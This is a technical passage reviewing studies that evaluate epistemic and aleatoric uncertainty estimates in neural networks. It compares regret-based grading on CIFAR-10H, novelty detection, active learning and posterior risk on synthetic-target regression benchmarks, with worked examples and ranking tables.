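Regret is the avoidable part of a network's expected loss at one input. It equals the network's expected loss minus that of an ideal predictor that outputs the true probability of every label. If *p* is the true probabilities and *q* is the network's, the regret under log loss (cross-entropy) is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over the classes. The ideal predictor's expected loss is the entropy of *p*, which is the aleatoric part of the network's expected loss.

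A dataset with one label per image does not reveal *p*, so Paplhám and colleagues use the CIFAR-10H vote shares as the true probabilities.

In the earlier example, 45 of 50 people call the image a cat and five call it a dog. No predictor can have an expected log loss below the entropy of the votes, 0.325 nats. The table compares three possible predictions and also gives their regret under the Brier loss, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, and under zero-one loss.

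| Network's probability of "cat" | Expected log loss | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier loss | Regret, zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.551 | 0.226 | 0.180 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.692 | 0.367 | 0.020 | 0 |

The overconfident prediction scores worst of the three under log loss, while the hesitant one scores worst under Brier loss. Zero-one regret is zero in every row because all three predictions give "cat" the highest probability.

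For an ideal Bayesian model, mutual information equals expected regret. In the earlier example of two confident, opposed ensemble members, the averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5). If either member is right, the log-loss regret of that average is 0.637 nats, which equals the mutual information. This equality can fail for real ensembles because the true distribution may be far from every member's prediction.

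Regret also includes errors not caused by a shortage of data. Lowering the confidence of the network in the last row would reduce its regret without any new examples. Paplhám and colleagues accept this and call the quantity "operational epistemic uncertainty". Regret does shrink with data, as an epistemic quantity should. Networks they trained on randomly chosen images averaged 2.19 nats of regret with 2,000 labels and 0.59 with 10,000.

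### From regret to a grade for each method

Paplhám and colleagues grade an epistemic estimate by imagining a system that rejects the images with the highest estimates and classifies the rest. They compute the average regret on the accepted images for every possible number of rejections, then average the results.

Suppose four images have regrets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. A perfect estimate ranks them in that order. As the number of accepted images rises from one to four, their average regret is 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the mean of these averages is 0.0875. A random order gives a mean of 0.2 on average, and an estimate that swaps the last two images gives 0.1125. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is random, that estimate scores (0.1125 − 0.0875) / (0.2 − 0.0875), or about 0.22.

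Rescaling removes differences in prediction quality, so a method that predicts poorly can still score well. Under log loss, the evidential network had the best rescaled score of the 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, at 0.15. Its score before rescaling was the worst, at 0.81 nats compared with 0.14 for the deep ensemble. The network ordered its own regrets well, but they were unusually large, so the good rescaled score does not show that it is safe to deploy.

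### Three tasks, three rankings

These are the ranks of seven of the 14 methods on CIFAR-10, where 1 is best. NatPN outputs a Dirichlet distribution, as the evidential network does.

| Method | Regret, log loss | Regret, Brier loss | Regret, zero-one loss | Novelty, similar images | Novelty, clearly different images | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
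| SWAG | 2 | 1 | 4 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| SNGP | 3 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| DDU | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
| Laplace approximation | 7 | 6 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| NatPN | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 |

The ranking of all 14 methods by log-loss regret had a rank correlation of 0.18 with novelty detection on similar images, 0.04 with novelty detection on clearly different images, and 0.18 with active learning. Random variation between training runs cannot explain these low correlations, because the regret rankings from two runs of the same methods had a correlation of 0.93.

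The slight agreement between regret and novelty detection comes from one method, NatPN, which ranked last at both. Its novelty AUROCs were below 26%, so it usually scored familiar inputs as more novel than novel ones. Without NatPN, the two correlations with novelty detection fall to −0.03 and −0.20.

The ranking of methods by regret also depends on the choice of loss, which can move a method from 1st place to 13th. The rankings under the three losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 with one another. The zero-one regret ranking was closer to the ranking for novelty detection on similar images (0.53) than to either of the other regret rankings. With 14 methods, a correlation below 0.53 could easily be chance, so these figures cannot establish which tasks are closest.

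Results on other datasets were similar, with one partial exception. On the image datasets with several labels per image, the median correlation between the regret and novelty rankings was 0.21, excluding three datasets where the regret ranking was unstable. The exception was APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs whose apparent ages many people had guessed. There the correlation reached 0.64 for networks trained on all the guesses, but fell to 0.17 when each training face had only one age.

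### Why a perfect epistemic estimate can lose

Paplhám and colleagues explain the disagreement by deriving the ideal score for each task. The best novelty score depends only on how common an input is in the two sources, and the best image to label is the one that most improves the retrained network's predictions overall. Regret concerns the current network's error on one input. In a one-dimensional example, they marked the 20% of inputs that ranked highest on each task's ideal score. For any two tasks, the inputs marked for both were at most 35% of those marked for at least one.

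They also tested a perfect epistemic estimate in active learning. The collections with several labels per image let them compute the true regret of every image in the pool, and they chose the images where it was highest. With one label per chosen image, average accuracy was 1% to 7% lower than with random choice on six of seven collections. When each image came with all its annotators' votes, average accuracy stayed within 3% of random choice. Standard scores from the same network, such as the entropy of its prediction, did better than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

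On the faces, by contrast, choosing by true regret beat random choice by about 3% with all the guesses and 8% with a single age. Choosing by regret is therefore not always harmful, but success in active learning is weak evidence that an estimate matches regret.

Accuracy in active learning mostly reflects how little regret a network has, whether or not its epistemic estimates locate that regret. In a comparison of 31 rules for choosing which CIFAR-10 images to label for the same ResNet-18, higher accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with lower average Brier regret, but only 0.47 with how well the networks' epistemic estimates ranked the images by regret. Under log loss, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.17.

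### Ambiguity and regret overlap on CIFAR-10H

On CIFAR-10H, the supposedly aleatoric estimate usually predicted regret better than the epistemic estimate did. Under log loss, it ranked the images by regret at least as well for 13 of the 14 methods, all except DDU. For the deep ensemble, the epistemic estimate scored 0.45 and the aleatoric estimate 0.48. The gap was much larger under zero-one loss, where they scored 0.07 and 0.35.

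This is probably because most of the networks' regret is on ambiguous images. Paplhám and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the true aleatoric part and the log-loss regret. They take this as a warning about the 2024 ImageNet benchmark, which treated a high correlation between a method's two estimates as a failure. The evidential network had the best regret grade even though its two estimates had a correlation of 0.999.

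Noise in the votes probably inflates the 0.87 correlation, however, because the entropy and the regret are both computed from the same 50 votes. A careless click can make a clear image look ambiguous and a good prediction look bad. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 99.99% and one person in 50 clicks "dog" by mistake, its regret rises from practically zero to 0.086 nats. Estimating the entropy from half of the votes and the regret from the other half would show how much of the correlation remains without this shared noise.

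To test separation without relying on correlation, Paplhám and colleagues consider systems that must limit both their total expected loss and their regret. They prove that the best score for deciding which inputs to refuse is always

(1 − λ) × true aleatoric part + λ × regret

for some λ between ½ and 1. At ½, the system refuses the inputs with the highest total loss, and at 1 it considers regret alone.

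Suppose a network correctly gives even odds for a half-closed loop, but gives a clear 7 only a 60% probability of being a 7. The loop has an aleatoric part of 0.69 nats and no regret, while the 7 has no aleatoric part and a regret of 0.51 nats. The system should refuse the loop first if λ is below about 0.58, and the 7 first if λ is higher. A method that estimates the two quantities separately and accurately could handle both cases by changing the weights.

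Current methods gain little from having two estimates. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best achievable trade-offs, where 0 is perfect and 1 is random. On Pig and Treeversity#6, two collections where total loss and regret clearly differ, the typical shortfalls were 0.40 and 0.28. Combining the two estimates reduced these shortfalls by only 4% and 9% compared with the better single estimate, even though the researchers used the test images to pick the best weights. On most of the other collections, ranking the images by total loss or by regret gives such similar orders that one good score would be enough.

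### Posterior risk

Wizgall and colleagues object that regret can be low by luck. A model may guess correctly in a region where it has no data, and its regret there is zero even though nothing in the data justified the guess. They also object to the usual Bayesian alternative, the spread of a model's plausible predictions, because a model that is too simple can be consistently wrong with almost no spread.

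The target, posterior risk, is the deployed model's expected loss averaged over the functions that remain plausible given the training data. Suppose the data leave two curves equally plausible at some input, one passing through 10 and the other through 14. The noise around either curve has variance 1, and the model predicts 13. Under squared loss, the posterior risk has three parts.

| Part | Calculation | Value |
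|---|---|---|
| Expected Bayes error: the noise that remains even for someone who knows the right curve | Noise variance | 1 |
| Spread of the plausible curves around their centre, 12 | Average of (10 − 12)² and (14 − 12)² | 4 |
| Deployment gap: the distance of the model's prediction from that centre | (13 − 12)² | 1 |
| Posterior risk | Sum | 6 |

The Bayes error is the aleatoric part, and the other two components together are the epistemic part, which is 5 here. If the true curve passes through 14 and the model predicts 14, its regret is zero, but its epistemic part is 8 because the data did not favor 14 over 10. An ensemble whose members all predict 13 would give an epistemic uncertainty estimate of zero.

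For a classifier under log loss, the same split gives the expected entropy of the plausible label probabilities, their mutual information, and the divergence of the classifier's prediction from the average of those probabilities. Wizgall and colleagues derived this version but did not test it.

### Real inputs with synthetic targets

Calculating posterior risk requires knowing which functions were plausible. Wizgall and colleagues took 13 tables of real measurements, on subjects such as concrete, diamonds and bicycle hire, and kept the inputs but replaced the targets. They computed the new targets with a random function from a known family and added noise of a known size. Updating that family with the training data gives the correct distribution over the functions that remain plausible, and they drew 1,000 functions from it.

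They varied three features of the tasks.

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Family of functions | Gaussian processes; sums of 200 decision trees, which produce sudden jumps; small neural networks, which produce smooth curves |
| Noise | Constant; rising steadily in one direction; high in two separate regions; jumping at a boundary |
| Training data | Spread evenly over the inputs; or missing from the outermost fifth of them |

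The combinations give 312 tasks, each run with ten random seeds. If the calculations are correct, the true function should fall inside the central 90% of the plausible range about 90% of the time, and it did for all three families.

They tested 17 methods, including neural networks, tree ensembles and Gaussian processes. They tuned each one only on how well it predicted held-out targets, so the tuning didn't favour any particular split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

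### Rankings under posterior risk

Average rank correlations with the corresponding true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic estimates and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric estimates. VLGP, a Gaussian-process method, and SNGP-Het, a version of SNGP that also predicts the noise, were the best at both. Evidential regression was among the worst, although an evidential classifier had ranked first by log-loss regret on CIFAR-10H. The two evidential methods differ in design and were tested on different benchmarks, so the contrast is mainly a reason not to judge a family of methods by one benchmark.

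Every method's epistemic estimate tracked the spread of plausible functions better than the full epistemic uncertainty. The estimates therefore miss the deployment gap, the part of that uncertainty that comes from the model's own bias. They only weakly tracked the error relative to the true function (the regret under squared loss).

Spectral normalization, a component of DDU, helped more here than in DDU's own novelty tests. In the four methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single network's features, it raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11. Stronger weight regularization gave at most half that gain. Spectral normalization made no difference to ensembles, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between networks.

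### Excess entanglement

Wizgall and colleagues know both true uncertainties, so they can measure how much of the correlation between a method's two estimates is unwarranted. This excess entanglement is the correlation between the estimates minus the correlation between the true values. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the estimates are less correlated than they should be.

| Method | Correlation of the two estimates | Excess, full epistemic part | Excess, spread only | Excess, error against the one true function |
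|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGBoost-NIG (boosted trees) | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 | +0.85 |
| Evidential network | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.44 |
| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.21 | +0.09 | +0.38 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 | +0.32 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.22 |

Whether a method's uncertainty estimates are too entangled depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. For the deep ensemble, the correct correlation is about 0.26, 0.43 or 0.14, depending on the definition, so its measured correlation of 0.36 is too high under two definitions and slightly too low under the other. Under the definition that Wizgall and colleagues prefer, the full epistemic part, every method they measured was too entangled. A correlation between estimates is therefore hard to interpret even when the correct value is available.

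### Red wine as a novel input

The same researchers compared their ranking with a novelty test. They trained the methods on chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether the epistemic estimates were higher for red wines than for held-out white wines.

Red wines differ so much from white ones that distance from the training data alone separates them with an AUROC of 98%. A second version kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data, so the red ones stood out only by their unusual combinations of measurements.

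| Method | AUROC, all wines (rank of 17) | AUROC, matched distance (rank of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| VLGP | 97.9% (2) | 53.4% (9) |
| SNGP-Het | 97.6% (4) | 54.7% (7) |
| Deep ensemble | 96.8% (6) | 66.6% (1) |
| Evidential network | 48.2% (17) | 56.9% (4) |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 99.7% | 95.4% |

On all wines, the novelty ranking agreed well with the posterior-risk ranking (Kendall's *W* = 0.89, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.78). With matched distances, the correlation was between −0.02 and 0.28. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that novelty detection cannot directly measure the quality of an epistemic estimate, because the choice of novel inputs determines which methods score best.

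The strong agreement on all wines is compatible with the near-zero correlations on CIFAR-10H because the targets differ. Posterior risk and distance both rise wherever training data are scarce, and half of the 312 tasks left out the outermost inputs. Regret on CIFAR-10H covers only familiar test images.

The epistemic estimates of VLGP and SNGP-Het, the benchmark's winners, hardly changed between the matched white and red wines. A reference Gaussian process was more uncertain about the reds even after matching, so a good estimate should have been higher for them. The novelty test may have found a real weakness that doesn't show in the average over the 312 tasks.

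### How far the rankings carry over

Wizgall and colleagues tested only regression on tables, in which a model predicts a number from at most 21 measurements, so applying their results to image classifiers is an inference. The noise in their tasks is fixed in advance and does not depend on the true function. In classification, the function being learned is the label probabilities, so learning more about it also changes the best estimate of the ambiguity. Image networks also have to learn their own features, and feature collapse occurs in that step.

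Wizgall and colleagues describe their rankings as stable within regression. Their figures for the epistemic ranking correspond to an average rank correlation of about 0.72 between any two families of functions and 0.76 between any two datasets. The best and worst methods were the same for every family, but the order in the middle of the table is less certain, and methods ranked higher when the true functions resembled their assumptions.

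Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, show how unstable comparisons can be when data are scarce. They trained six methods on 50 random samples at each training-set size from five regression datasets. For four of these datasets, the table gives the probability that MC Dropout is better on average than a deep ensemble.

| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
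|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 98% | 100% | 94% | 2% | Not tested |
| Concrete | 91% | 84% | 83% | 45% | 95% |
| Yacht | 13% | 1% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kin8nm | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The winner depends on the dataset, and on the energy data it also depends on the amount of training data. A probability near 100% that one method is better on average does not guarantee that it would win another experiment. On a fifth, artificial dataset, Zhan and colleagues were practically certain with 50 examples that MC Dropout was better on average, but it would win a single new experiment only 72% of the time.

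This evidence applies only partly to the epistemic rankings. Zhan and colleagues scored each method's whole predicted distribution against the outcome, without separating the two kinds of uncertainty, and most of their training sets were smaller than those of Wizgall and colleagues, which had 336 to 4,771 examples. But both benchmarks use the concrete data, on which Wizgall and colleagues used 348 training examples. That is between a size at which Zhan and colleagues could not tell the two methods apart and one at which they nearly could.

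### When novelty detection is the right test

These objections don't apply to novelty detection when the task is to detect novel inputs, as Wizgall and colleagues acknowledge. Paplhám and colleagues ask researchers to name the decision that an estimate should support. If a digit reader must reject photographs of shoes, its designers need to know how often it does, which its regret on familiar digits doesn't measure.

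Regret cannot replace the novelty test in that case, because it requires true label probabilities, which a shoe lacks under Mukhoti and colleagues' definition. Novelty tests also need no repeated labels or synthetic targets, so anyone can run one on a working system. But given the wine results, the novel inputs in the test must resemble those the system will meet.

Epistemic estimates may not be the best tool for detecting novelty. For the face photographs, Paplhám and colleagues used drawings, dolls and animals as novel inputs. The 14 methods' epistemic estimates separated these inputs from real faces with AUROCs of 48% to 68%. A simple classifier trained on the same features, with examples of both, reached 98%.
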